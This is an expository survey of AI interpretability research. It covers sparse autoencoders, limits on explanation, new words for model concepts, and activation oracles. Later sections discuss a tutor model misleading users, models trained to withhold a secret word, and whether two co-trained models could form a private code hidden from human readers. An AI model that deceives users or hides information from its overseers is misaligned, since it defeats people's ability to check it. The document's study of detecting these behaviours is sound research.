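| Model | Facts: normal | Facts: shuffled | Facts: unnatural | Arithmetic: normal | Arithmetic: shuffled | Arithmetic: unnatural |
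|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 99% | 29% | 63% | 58% | 18% | 50% |
| Llama-3-70B | 97% | 73% | 93% | 100% | 38% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 61% | 88% | 95% | 25% | 53% |

All three did much better on the unnatural strings than on the shuffled sentences, so the search added something useful beyond the original words. The models in the table come from two companies, so the strings can't depend on one network's accidental connections, as the number lists seem to.

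Models could also learn from the strings. Duan and colleagues trained three base models to follow instructions using 1,000 instruction-answer pairs, with each instruction replaced by an unnatural version. In a standard comparison, these models won about half the time against models trained on normal instructions.

It is less clear that people can't read these strings. An unnatural version of a problem about starfish still contains the words "starfish" and "arms" and most of the numbers. When Duan and colleagues deleted one token at a time, removing words from the original sentence generally had the largest effect on the model. Strings built without any of the original words worked much less well. A patient reader might therefore answer some of the questions too, by picking out the familiar words and guessing how they fit together.

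In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about nonsense prompts that make a model produce a particular sentence. They quote an example from earlier work, "Produ bundcules cation of stars efect", which is more reliable than a proper question at getting some models to explain how stars form. In 73% of the 208 ten-token prompts they examined for one model, at least one token was unnecessary. The last token was nearly always essential, and often led naturally into the sentence that followed.

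The four researchers, who already knew the model's output, then marked the tokens that looked important. The tokens they marked had a median of 2 possible replacements that left the output unchanged, compared with 15 for the others. So people can partly explain these prompts once they know the output, but predicting the output from the prompt alone would be much harder.

### Facts about the writer

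Models can also find information that people overlook in readable text. Suppose someone mentions in different messages that July is cold, that the school year starts in February and that they are busy "this arvo". Together, these clues suggest that the person is in Australia. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023), the first comprehensive study of how well language models infer such personal facts, found that removing identifying details from the text did not reliably prevent these inferences.

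*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) measured this in people's conversations with chatbots, after removing everything they had explicitly said about themselves. It reports an F1 score, which combines the share of a group's members that the model identifies with how often the model is right when it names that group, and a perfect score is 1.

| | Always guessing the largest group | Simpler statistical model | Llama-3.3-70B |
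|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |

The model typically needed only the first 5% of a person's messages to settle on the right gender or country. The study attributes the results partly to leftover clues and partly to stereotypes. A stereotype can raise the average score while giving wrong answers about everyone who doesn't fit it.

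A single accuracy figure can hide such failures. In *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026), Claude inferred authors' race from their posts with 79% accuracy. But 79% of the authors were White, so always answering "White" would have been equally accurate. Claude correctly identified 96% of White authors and did little better than chance for every other group.

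People often fail to anticipate these inferences. In *Beyond PII* (2025), participants read short texts and guessed which personal facts a model could infer from them, and did only slightly better than chance. The experiment did not test whether participants could make the same inferences themselves. Most people can follow the reasoning once someone lists the clues, so this kind of hidden signal is the easiest to explain.

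### Labels for directions inside a model

All of these experiments started from a trait or a sentence that the researchers had chosen. To find signals that nobody has thought of, researchers can search a model's activations with a sparse autoencoder. Because of superposition, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. As *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) explains, the autoencoder rewrites the activations x as a sum of directions:

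x ≈ x₀ + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x₀ is a fixed starting point, each dᵢ is a direction, and fᵢ(x) measures how active that direction is. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes the standard design, which calculates all the fᵢ in one step and sets negative values to zero. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

where x̂ is the rebuilt version of x. The first term penalises errors, and the second penalises using many directions at once. A larger λ gives fewer active directions but a worse copy.

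An autoencoder can produce many thousands of directions, too many for people to label by hand. In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a way to label single units automatically, and researchers now also use it for directions. One language model reads passages that strongly activate a unit and proposes a label, such as "mentions of rain". Another model receives only the label and predicts how active the unit will be on each word of some passages. The label's score depends on how closely these predictions match the real activations.

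In a simpler version, the second model only predicts whether a direction will be active in a passage. Suppose a direction is active in 50 of 100 passages. If the label "mentions of rain" leads the model to pick 40 of those 50, and 10 of the others by mistake, it is right about 80 passages. Guessing would get about 50 right. But the direction might instead respond to cancelled outdoor events, which would fit many of the same passages. So a label with a high score is useful for prediction but may not be exactly right.

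Few single units do well on this test. Bills and colleagues labelled all 307,200 units in the main layers of GPT-2 XL, an old language model, and just over 1,000 of the labels (about 0.3%) scored 0.8 or more out of 1. Later in 2023, Cunningham and colleagues found that directions from sparse autoencoders get better scores than single units. The share of directions with good labels depends on the pass mark, the labelling model and the choice of passages. For example, testing a label only on passages that strongly activate a direction can hide weaker responses to something else.

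### What a missing label could mean

The rebuilt activations are never a perfect copy. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) studied the difference, x − x̂, and found that a linear formula could predict about half of it from the original activations. Larger autoencoders also mostly made large errors on the same pieces of text as smaller ones. Some of the difference may have a structure that a short sum of directions can't describe well, rather than consisting of rare features that adding more directions should gradually capture.

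Some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which needs at least two dimensions. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) uses a mathematical model to show that an autoencoder could use large numbers of directions to represent small pieces of one such shape. The autoencoder would then find far fewer features than it has directions. Each piece might be hard to label even if the whole shape had an obvious meaning.

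When a direction has no good label, the autoencoder may be the cause. Researchers can check this by training it again with different random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose did this in 2025 with a large autoencoder for Llama 3 8B, and only about 30% of the directions appeared in both versions. A direction that doesn't reappear may still describe something real, but it is poor evidence of a concept that the model uses.

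A label may also be poor because of the model that wrote it. The labelling model reads only a few passages, and it may lack specialist knowledge or miss a pattern in spacing or word position. If an expert or a stronger model writes a label that predicts new activations well, the problem was the first label. Press and Golubev's chess experiment suggests that this could be common, since ordinary concepts could explain more of the moves than any one language model did.

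A machine-only concept is the most interesting explanation for low label scores, but it needs the most evidence. The scores alone can't distinguish it from the other explanations. The direction should also reappear in new autoencoders, good labellers should fail to describe it, and removing it should change the model's answers. Finally, it should help with new cases. Blank and colleagues' random directions changed a teacher's outputs and a student could learn them, even though they had no meaning, so those two effects aren't enough evidence.

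A good label can also be incomplete. Blank and colleagues found a direction for a preference for cats. The label "cats" would probably score well on ordinary text, but it would omit the direction's effect on which numbers the model puts in a list.

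## Can an explanation be both faithful and understandable?

A label such as "cats" is easy to understand but can be incomplete. Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that models with hidden features always force a choice between explanations that people can understand and explanations that are true of the model. Written out in steps, their argument is:

1. The model relies on features that are meaningless to people.
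2. A faithful explanation has to mention the features the model relies on.
3. An explanation that mentions meaningless features is not human-meaningful.
4. So no explanation is both faithful and human-meaningful, as long as the model stays as it is.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to find fault with at least one of them.

### Hidden features with simple descriptions

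The relabelling experiments are good evidence that image classifiers rely on patterns people don't notice, but they don't show that those patterns are meaningless. Ilyas and colleagues call the features "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans". Brittleness doesn't imply incomprehensibility, because a brittle feature can still have a simple description.

In the paper's example of two clouds of points, the narrow direction is a non-robust feature, but anyone who follows the arithmetic knows what it is, why it predicts the label and how an adversary can reverse it. Nobody has a description like this for most of the non-robust features in real photographs. Those features are meaningless to people in the sense that nobody has worked out what they are, which may change.

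### How much an explanation has to mention

For many purposes, an explanation can also be faithful without mentioning every feature the model relies on. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that people can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. They add that people must also choose how to measure precision, and that both the scale and the measure depend on what the explanation is for.

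Suppose a hospital learns that a third of a network's score for pneumonia comes from faint texture outside the lungs. This statement is true of the model, though it doesn't describe the hidden feature. A doctor can understand it and decide not to trust the network on a new scanner. It would not help a researcher who wanted to know what the texture reveals about the disease.

Leaving out the hidden feature altogether can make an explanation easier to read but less faithful. Ilyas and colleagues point out that some methods make explanations look better by building in assumptions about what a good explanation looks like. Such methods can hide the scattered patterns that the model really uses.

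### Infrared light and protein folding

People can also understand things they can't perceive. Nobody can see infrared light, but people can still understand an explanation of how a television remote works that mentions it. Cameras can turn infrared into visible pictures, and it is the same kind of wave as visible light, with a longer wavelength. Buckner gives the similar example of plumage with colours that only birds can see. Such examples are a serious problem for the 2019 argument, which assumes that people can't understand a feature if they can't recognise it.

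A defender of the argument can reply that infrared comes with a compact theory. A single number, the wavelength, relates it to visible light, and most of what people know about light still applies. A hidden feature, by contrast, might be a weighted sum of thousands of pixel values, with no rule behind the weights. An instrument could show the feature's value for any photograph, but its user would know only that the reading predicts "ship", not what it measures.

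Protein folding may be a real case in which a faithful explanation would not be understandable. According to Buckner, scientists used to predict the shapes of proteins with energy models. The principles behind these models are elegant once understood, but their accuracy seemed limited. AlphaFold beat the best of them on 40 of 43 test proteins in its first competition. Later work suggested that networks succeed at such tasks by finding "interaction fingerprints", complex patterns distributed along the whole protein chain. Buckner speculates that these fingerprints resemble the features in photographs that people cannot perceive, and he doubts that explanations based on them would give people a feeling of understanding.

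It is hard to know whether a missing theory will ever be found. William Herschel detected infrared in 1800 with a thermometer placed just beyond the red end of the sun's spectrum, but physicists had no electromagnetic theory of light to explain it until the 1860s. The 2019 argument therefore works only against explanations that use the concepts people have now. To rule out all future explanations, it would also need the premise that some of the model's features have no description that people could ever learn to use.

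### Alien concepts

A feature that people could never learn to describe would be an "alien concept", in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's term. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that few or no such concepts matter to a network's behaviour. In its strong form, people can understand everything important to that behaviour. In its weak form, they can understand most of it, which could be measured as the share of the variation in the network's behaviour that an explanation accounts for. If even the weak form is false, Ayonrinde and Jaburi think researchers who study the insides of networks should consider changing their focus.

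Both forms apply only to intelligences within some "explanatory complexity class", which Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave for others to define. Without a definition, a defender of the principle could say that any network that turned out to be incomprehensible belonged to a higher class, and no evidence could count against the principle.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer an analogy from the physicist David Deutsch rather than an argument. Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps some intelligences are universal in a similar way and can understand any other intelligence of their class, given enough time, notes and tools.

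The trouble with the analogy is that a person can simulate something without understanding it. A language model with 7 billion weights does roughly 7 billion multiplications to produce one token. A person doing one multiplication a second, without sleeping, would need about 220 years to produce the same token by hand, and would still not know why it was right.

One successful explanation shows that a concept is not alien, but repeated failures cannot show that it is alien. It is more useful to measure how much of a model's behaviour people can explain as their tools improve. Optimism becomes more plausible if that share keeps rising, and pessimism becomes more plausible if it levels off while the unexplained features keep reappearing in newly trained networks and affecting their answers.

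The successes with grandmasters and ophthalmologists don't settle whether an explanation can be both faithful and understandable. The chess researchers kept only the concepts that another network could learn, and the confirmed retinal features account for little of the best networks' accuracy.

### Do different models converge?

Similarities between models offer a less direct reason for optimism. If networks with different designs and training data represent the world in the same way, they may have learned real structure in it, and people may already know much of that structure.

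*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that networks are converging in this way. Huh and colleagues found that as vision models and language models get larger, they become more alike in which items they represent as similar. If a vision model's activations are similar for two photographs, a language model's activations tend to be similar for their captions. They suggest that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality. Because people wrote most of the text that language models learn from, this convergence would also be some evidence that vision models are coming to organise the world as people do.

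*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that much of the apparent convergence came from the size of the models. With a fixed number of test items, some similarity scores rise as layers get wider, even if the two networks have nothing in common. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers that could match by chance.

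To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures and recalculated the score. They repeated this many times to find a threshold that unrelated networks would rarely exceed, then rescaled the real score so that the threshold became zero. For example, if the threshold is 0.2 and the real score is 0.6, the corrected score is (0.6 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.5. When they reported the best match among many layers, they also used the best match from each shuffle.

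They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned pictures. The table shows how strongly each similarity score correlated with the language model's capability.

| Similarity measure | What it compares | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | The overall pattern of similarities among all items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | The overall shape of the two sets of points | 0.89 | 0.39 |
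| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which ten items are closest to each item | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

More capable models are more alike in which items they represent as close neighbours, but there is much less evidence that their overall arrangements are alike. The exact distances between neighbours don't match either. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) attributes such conflicting results to the different criteria behind the measures, so a claim that models "converge" means little unless it specifies what has to match.

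Some of the similarity between models may come from their shared design rather than from what they learned about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) studied language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Untrained networks with random weights had an average CKA similarity of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for trained ones, so a shared design alone can make networks look alike. The trained models represented their inputs in similar ways but reasoned differently. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), researchers still don't agree on what the models are converging towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similar internal structure in two models doesn't settle what the structure represents.

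Even real convergence would be weak evidence that people can understand the models. Agreement about neighbours is a coarse test, because a network that recognised dogs by a pattern invisible to people would also place photographs of dogs close together. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that separately trained networks learn similar non-robust features, networks could even converge on features that people do not use. Feather and colleagues' unrecognisable images are weaker grounds for pessimism, because they may reflect quirks of one network rather than concepts that networks share.

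### Why a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

Several researchers have tried to settle the question with a proof. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats a model as a function f from inputs to outputs and an explanation as a simpler function g that approximates it. The complexity of a function, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that calculates it (its Kolmogorov complexity). Rao's Complexity Gap Theorem is:

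If K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x.

Here c is a constant that depends only on the programming language. To prove the result, suppose g gave the same output as f for every input. Then the shortest program for g would also calculate f, so K(f) would be at most K(g). This contradicts the assumption that g is simpler than f.

Suppose a model takes a whole number from 1 to 1,000,000 and answers "yes" to every even number except 371,294. A complete description has to identify the exception, which takes about 20 bits. The explanation "it says yes to even numbers" is shorter because it omits the exception, but it is wrong about one input in a million. The theorem guarantees at least one error but doesn't limit how rare or how harmless the errors can be.

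The theorem also compares the explanation with the shortest possible description of the model's behaviour, not with the size of the network. If someone trained a network with a million weights to recognise even numbers, "it outputs yes for even numbers" would be a perfect explanation and far shorter than the list of weights. No general method can calculate K, so researchers usually can't tell how far they could simplify a given network without introducing errors.

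### The trade-off between error and length

Rao also gives a lower limit on the error. Let ε(k) be the smallest worst-case error of any explanation with a complexity of at most k bits. If k is below K(f) − c, then

ε(k) ≥ min d(f(x), y), over all inputs x and all outputs y other than f(x)

where d measures the distance between two outputs. For a model that answers only yes or no, any wrong answer is completely wrong, so the worst-case error is as large as it can be. If the output can be any number, some other output is always as close as you like to the right one, and the limit is zero. For a model that outputs a probability, the formula therefore says almost nothing.

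For models whose output changes smoothly, Rao shows how long an accurate explanation might have to be. Suppose each input is between 0 and 1, and the output never changes faster than the inputs do. One way to describe such a model to within 0.1 is to divide the input space into a grid and record one output for each cell. This takes 5 cells for one input, 64 for two, and more than a trillion for ten.

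A description of that length always works, but some models have much shorter ones. For example, the average of ten inputs changes smoothly, and a person can describe it in a few words. Rao also states a lower limit, which would mean that the description of every smooth model grows quickly with the number of inputs. That can't be true of every smooth model, because a single number perfectly describes a model that always gives the same output.

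A similar problem affects Rao's theorem about random functions. For a table that assigns a random yes or no to each of a million inputs, Rao concludes that any explanation even slightly shorter than the table must be wrong about at least a quarter of the inputs. But an explanation could list three-quarters of the table and give the remaining inputs whichever answer is more common among them, and it would be wrong about at most an eighth of all inputs. Rao's proof supports the quarter figure only for explanations shorter than about 18% of the table's length.

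A random table has no short, accurate summary, but a network that works well on new examples can't be a random table. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks can generalise only because the world contains regularities, and regularities make shorter descriptions possible.

Explaining a model near a single input is easier than explaining the whole model. If the output never changes by more than the input does, one number describes the output to within 0.1 for all inputs within 0.1 of the starting point. Rao claims that explanations also stay short for larger regions around the input, but the proof leaves out the space needed to store a different output for each part of the region.

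### Short is not the same as understood

Rao uses K to represent the mental effort of understanding a function, which is the weakest step in applying the mathematics to people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file doesn't obviously give anyone more understanding than the original file. A street map takes far more bits to store than a random 12-character password, but people can understand the map well enough to find their way. How well someone understands an explanation depends on the concepts they already have, and K doesn't account for those.

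K also concerns only outputs. A program could match every answer of a network but reach those answers by a different method, as the two people who multiply 18 by 5 do. By Rao's standard it would be a perfect explanation, even though it would not describe what the network computes. The standard is therefore too weak in this respect, and it is too strict in another, since most users don't need an explanation that is right about every input.

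Rao's theorems rule out explanations that are both much simpler than the model and right about every input. The theorems don't involve perception and would apply equally to a model that used only visible features, so they don't show that hidden features are harder to explain than visible ones.

### When attributions are no better than guessing

Most people who want an explanation of a model's answer use a feature attribution, such as a saliency map, which gives each part of the input a number. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies methods with two properties that many researchers consider desirable. The first is that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline, such as a black image. The second is that if a model adds up separate contributions from its features, each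 feature's attribution depends only on that feature's contribution. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most popular methods, have both.

Suppose two loan models use only a person's income. Both give a score of 50 at an income of 30,000 and at the baseline income of zero. Near 30,000, the score rises with income in one model and falls in the other. Income is the only feature, so its attribution must equal the whole difference from the baseline score, which is 50 − 50 = 0 for both models. An applicant who earns 30,000 can't tell from the attribution whether earning more would raise their score.

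Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this problem is general. A sufficiently flexible model can combine any behaviour near the input with any attribution, because changing the model far from the input changes the attribution without affecting the nearby behaviour. In the worst case, a user who relies on the attribution to decide whether the output rises or falls is no more likely to say "rises" when it rises than when it falls. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough for the theorem to apply.

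A worst case might never occur in practice, so the researchers also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used each explanation method to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods, such as calculating the slope of the output at the input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to guessing. But the image tests treated each pixel as a separate feature, so they don't show how well a saliency map identifies a whole region.

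Changing the feature and running the model again does work, according to the same paper. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature does, and someone wants to know whether changing the feature by up to 5% can shift the output by at least 1%. By the paper's formula, five random trials would detect such an effect about 92% of the time, with no false alarms. For ten features changed together, the same approach takes about 20,000 trials. The theorem limits what a user can learn from one kind of summary, but a user with a precise question can often answer it by testing the model directly.

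*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related limit on ranking features by importance when some of them nearly duplicate each other. Suppose two patterns in an X-ray almost always occur together. One network may rely mainly on the first and an equally accurate network on the second. An accurate ranking will then differ between the networks, so any ranking used for both must be wrong about one of them. A shared ranking can avoid this error only by leaving some features unranked. A computer has checked the proof in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. The result matters for hidden features because they are often redundant, like the signals for race that appear all over a chest X-ray.

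Neither theorem depends on whether people can perceive or understand the features. The attributions for the loan models were uninformative even though people understand what income is.

### Is the valuable part the unexplainable part?

Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, makes a bolder claim than any of these theorems. The argument compares language models with expert systems, programs popular in the 1980s that applied if-then rules written down from interviews with experts:

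1. Suppose that someone could fully explain a language model.
2. The explanation would be a set of human-readable rules that describes the model's behaviour on every input.
3. Such a set of rules is equivalent to an expert system.
4. Expert systems are weaker than language models.
5. So the rules can't describe everything the model does, which contradicts the starting assumption.

Cheng concludes that a model's valuable capabilities are exactly the ones that rules can't capture.

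The expert systems of the 1980s contained only the rules that experts could state and engineers could type in. Their failure shows the limits of that method, but it doesn't show that every set of rules researchers might one day extract from a trained network would also fail.

The word "readable" is also ambiguous. A printout of a model's weights, with instructions for the arithmetic, is a set of rules in symbols people can read, and it is exactly as capable as the model. Cheng presumably means rules a person could follow and understand. But then the argument could show at most that no manageable set of rules covers everything a model does, which is close to what Rao had already argued.

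Even if a full explanation of a network were too long for anyone to read, some of its valuable capabilities could still be explained. A full account of how a city works would fill more books than anyone could read, but engineers can explain its water supply. One example in networks comes from chess. Researchers found that a chess network represented a move before it was due, and planning ahead is surely valuable in chess.

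Cheng also argues that language and logic are discrete while networks are continuous, so translating a network into language must always lose some information. But a short equation in discrete symbols describes the continuous swing of an idealised pendulum, and the computers that run language models store every weight with a finite number of digits. On whether models can explain themselves, Cheng cites Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The theorem limits what a formal system can prove, but it doesn't stop a program from containing a complete description of itself, as programs that print their own source code do.

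Cheng accepts that interpretability research is worthwhile because it can explain parts of a model and reduce the most dangerous blind spots. This is hard to reconcile with the main claim. A model's most dangerous capabilities are likely to be among its most powerful, so if the powerful capabilities were exactly the unexplainable ones, the research would fail to explain the capabilities people most need to understand.

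## Can people be taught a machine's concepts?

When an explanation relies on a concept that people lack, researchers can try to teach it. This worked to some extent for grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves and for doctors who practised on pictures of the retina. More general proposals include coining new words for a model's concepts, having a model tutor its users, and translating activations into English.

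### What counts as having learned a concept

People can repeat an explanation, or find it convincing, without learning anything from it. A better test of learning is whether they outperform similar people who did not study the explanation on new cases. This can mean predicting the model's output more accurately or doing the task itself more accurately, and the two can conflict. For example, knowing that a network relies on chest tubes to detect collapsed lungs helps a doctor predict when it will report one, but doesn't help the doctor diagnose an untreated one.

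In 1988 the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed a demanding version of this test. He called a program an "ultra-strong" learner if its predictions improve, it expresses what it has learned in symbols, and people who study those symbols perform better themselves. Later definitions of machine learning mostly kept only the requirement that predictions improve, because accuracy is easier to measure than comprehensibility. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues tried to put Michie's test into practice in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018).

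Muggleton and colleagues used software that learns rules from examples and writes them as logical statements. In a task with a chemistry theme, the facts had the form q1(ab, ac), meaning that a link of type q1 leads from ab to ac. Other examples showed pairs that did or did not have a relation called "exo". The rule was that X has this relation to Y if links lead from X to some Z and from Z to Y, whether the links are of type q1 or q2.

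Participants could not work out the relation from the examples, but they could apply the software's rule correctly. In slides about the study, Muggleton and colleagues list 43 participants, all cognitive science students with a good background in Prolog, a programming language based on rules like this one. They conclude that some concepts are hard for people to discover but easy to understand once explained.

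However, people already have the concept in this example. If q1 means "is the father of" and q2 means "is the mother of", the rule defines a grandparent. The participants had failed to recognise a familiar structure in unfamiliar material, which is a much smaller gap than lacking the concept. Applying a written rule is also easier than learning a concept well enough to use it from memory. The software is also designed to produce readable rules, whereas a neural network produces weights.

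Another of their experiments is more relevant to machine concepts. Software of this kind can invent an intermediate concept without giving it a meaningful name. For example, it might define "p1" as "father or mother" and then define a grandparent as a p1 of a p1. Participants answered more questions correctly when they recognised what such a symbol stood for. They also had trouble with "ancestor", whose definition is short but refers to itself, so even a short rule can be hard to follow.

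### New words

Naming a machine's concept might make it easier to understand. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people need new words for the concepts that machines have and people don't. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would be too specific to be useful, while "thing" is too general to convey much. They also hope that new words will discourage false assumptions. For example, researchers found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a review was positive and called it the "sentiment neuron", which makes it easy to assume that the unit matches the human idea of sentiment.

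Their method adds a word to a language model's vocabulary:

1. Create a new token, w, with its own embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model.
2. Put the token into ordinary prompts, such as "Give me a w answer".
3. For each prompt x, collect a response y⁺ that shows the concept and a response y⁻ that doesn't.
4. Adjust the embedding E to make responses like y⁺ more likely, and keep every other weight fixed.

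Step 4 amounts to

minimise over E the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻)

where L is a loss that falls as the model comes to favour y⁺ over y⁻. Because nothing else changes, the model works exactly as before on any prompt that doesn't contain the new word.

In one demonstration, Gemma, a small Google model, learned a new word for keeping to a requested length. On the test prompts, Gemma never met the length limits when the request used the word "ensure", but did so much more often when the new word replaced it.

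Another new word stood for variety. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find a given number within 40 tries over 99% of the time. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it found the number within 100 tries only about 20% of the time. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses became much more varied.

People already understand length and variety, so these words teach human concepts to the machine. A third experiment started with a concept from the machine. Gemma rated several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained a word on the difference between its highest-rated and lowest-rated answers. When asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this new sense, Gemma produced answers with an average rating of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely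 not good, Gemma refused on safety grounds, and the researchers noticed that refusals were often among its lowest-rated answers.

People made this small discovery about Gemma by reading the answers and looking for what they had in common. The word gave them a convenient way to produce examples. Hewitt and colleagues accept that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean understanding it.

### Asking a model what a new word means

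Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, went on to ask the model what its new words meant. They trained words for seven simple concepts on a later version of Gemma, then asked it questions such as what a "w answer" is like. Another model condensed the replies into one description. To check a description, they put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether Gemma's answers changed in the same way. In the table, 0% is Gemma's normal behaviour and 100% matches the examples used to train the word.

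| Concept | New word | Description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of the word "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Most of the descriptions worked well, although Gemma had never trained on descriptions of the words. But a description can pass this test without being accurate. The one for wrong answers contained instructions to be unhelpful, truncate sentences or reply with random characters. Those instructions produce answers that a grader will mark as wrong, but they describe incorrect answers poorly.

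Some synonyms made no sense to people. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that stood for one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. A person can learn that "lack" shortens these models' answers and correctly predict their behaviour on new questions without knowing why the word has this effect.

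One new word came closest to naming a concept that people lack. It referred to answers to which Gemini would assign a higher probability than to a reference answer, which nobody can judge reliably by reading. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time when the prompt used the word, compared with 28% when it contained five examples instead. This is good evidence that a word can control a property of a model's answers that people can't perceive. But neither study tested whether people who used the new words got better at recognising the concepts, so neither shows that anyone learned one.

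### A model as a tutor

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that language models act like human teachers, who ask questions to find out what a student has misunderstood. In "agentic interpretability", a model holds a long conversation with a user, keeps track of what the user knows, and offers help without waiting for the right question. The user should then be better able to predict what the model will do.

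They imagine, for example, a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It would find out that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional plans, introduce a concept under a made-up name such as "super_chess_37", and set puzzles slightly too hard for the player to solve alone. The grandmasters in the real study had to infer the concepts from solved positions, so a tutor that could answer their questions might well have taught them more.

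Kim and colleagues present this as a research programme but don't test it. The little evidence on explanations written by language models is discouraging. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), which borrows Michie's term, concludes in its subtitle that such explanations "do not yet suffice" for teaching people an active learning strategy, a way of choosing what to find out next.

Conversation is also incomplete as a way of explaining a model. A tutor covers what the student asks about and what seems useful, so a dangerous behaviour that neither of them raises can go unnoticed. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend other methods for high-stakes safety work, especially if the model might be deceptive. They also expect evaluation to be difficult, because each student's replies change the lesson.

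A misleading tutor is a more serious problem than an incomplete one. A model that tracks a user's beliefs can produce explanations that the user will accept whether or not they are true. Training that rewards user satisfaction could lead to this even if the model isn't deceptive. Kim and colleagues suggest that researchers question the model while changing its activations, then compare its explanations with the effects they observe. A simpler precaution is to have someone other than the tutor set the final test, because a student could pass a test of the tutor's own puzzles by learning a false rule that happens to fit them.

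### Translating activations into English

Researchers can avoid relying on a model's account of itself by training a second model to read its activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take activations as part of a prompt and answer questions about them. The training set had about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a sentence was positive or which words came next.

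The oracles were tested on models that other researchers had trained to withhold information. Some of these models gave hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without ever outputting it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of looking inside the model. On a task with hidden instructions, it scored 59%, compared with 52% for the earlier method. The oracles had never been trained on activations from models like these, so they had learned something general about reading activations.

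Activation oracles' answers are often hard to check. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites another team's finding that about half of the free-text answers from one set of oracles were too generic to test. A question can also lead an oracle towards a plausible guess.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a Claude model together. The verbaliser receives an activation h, without a question about it, and writes a short description. The reconstructor receives only that description and produces an activation ĥ. Training lowers the squared distance ‖h − ĥ‖², so the description has to contain enough information to rebuild the activation. This training doesn't require anyone to know in advance what the activation means.

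The score is the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if it is perfect. The verbaliser starts by imitating Claude's summaries of the text, which gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raises the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The method has helped explain real faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, as if the model were treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for and find training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

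### Checking a fluent description

Two models trained together could develop a private code that looks like English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers also tested whether Claude uses what the descriptions mention. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude usually finished the couplet with "rabbit", and the description mentioned a rabbit before Claude began the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, changed related words too, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two results to Claude's activations, the rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

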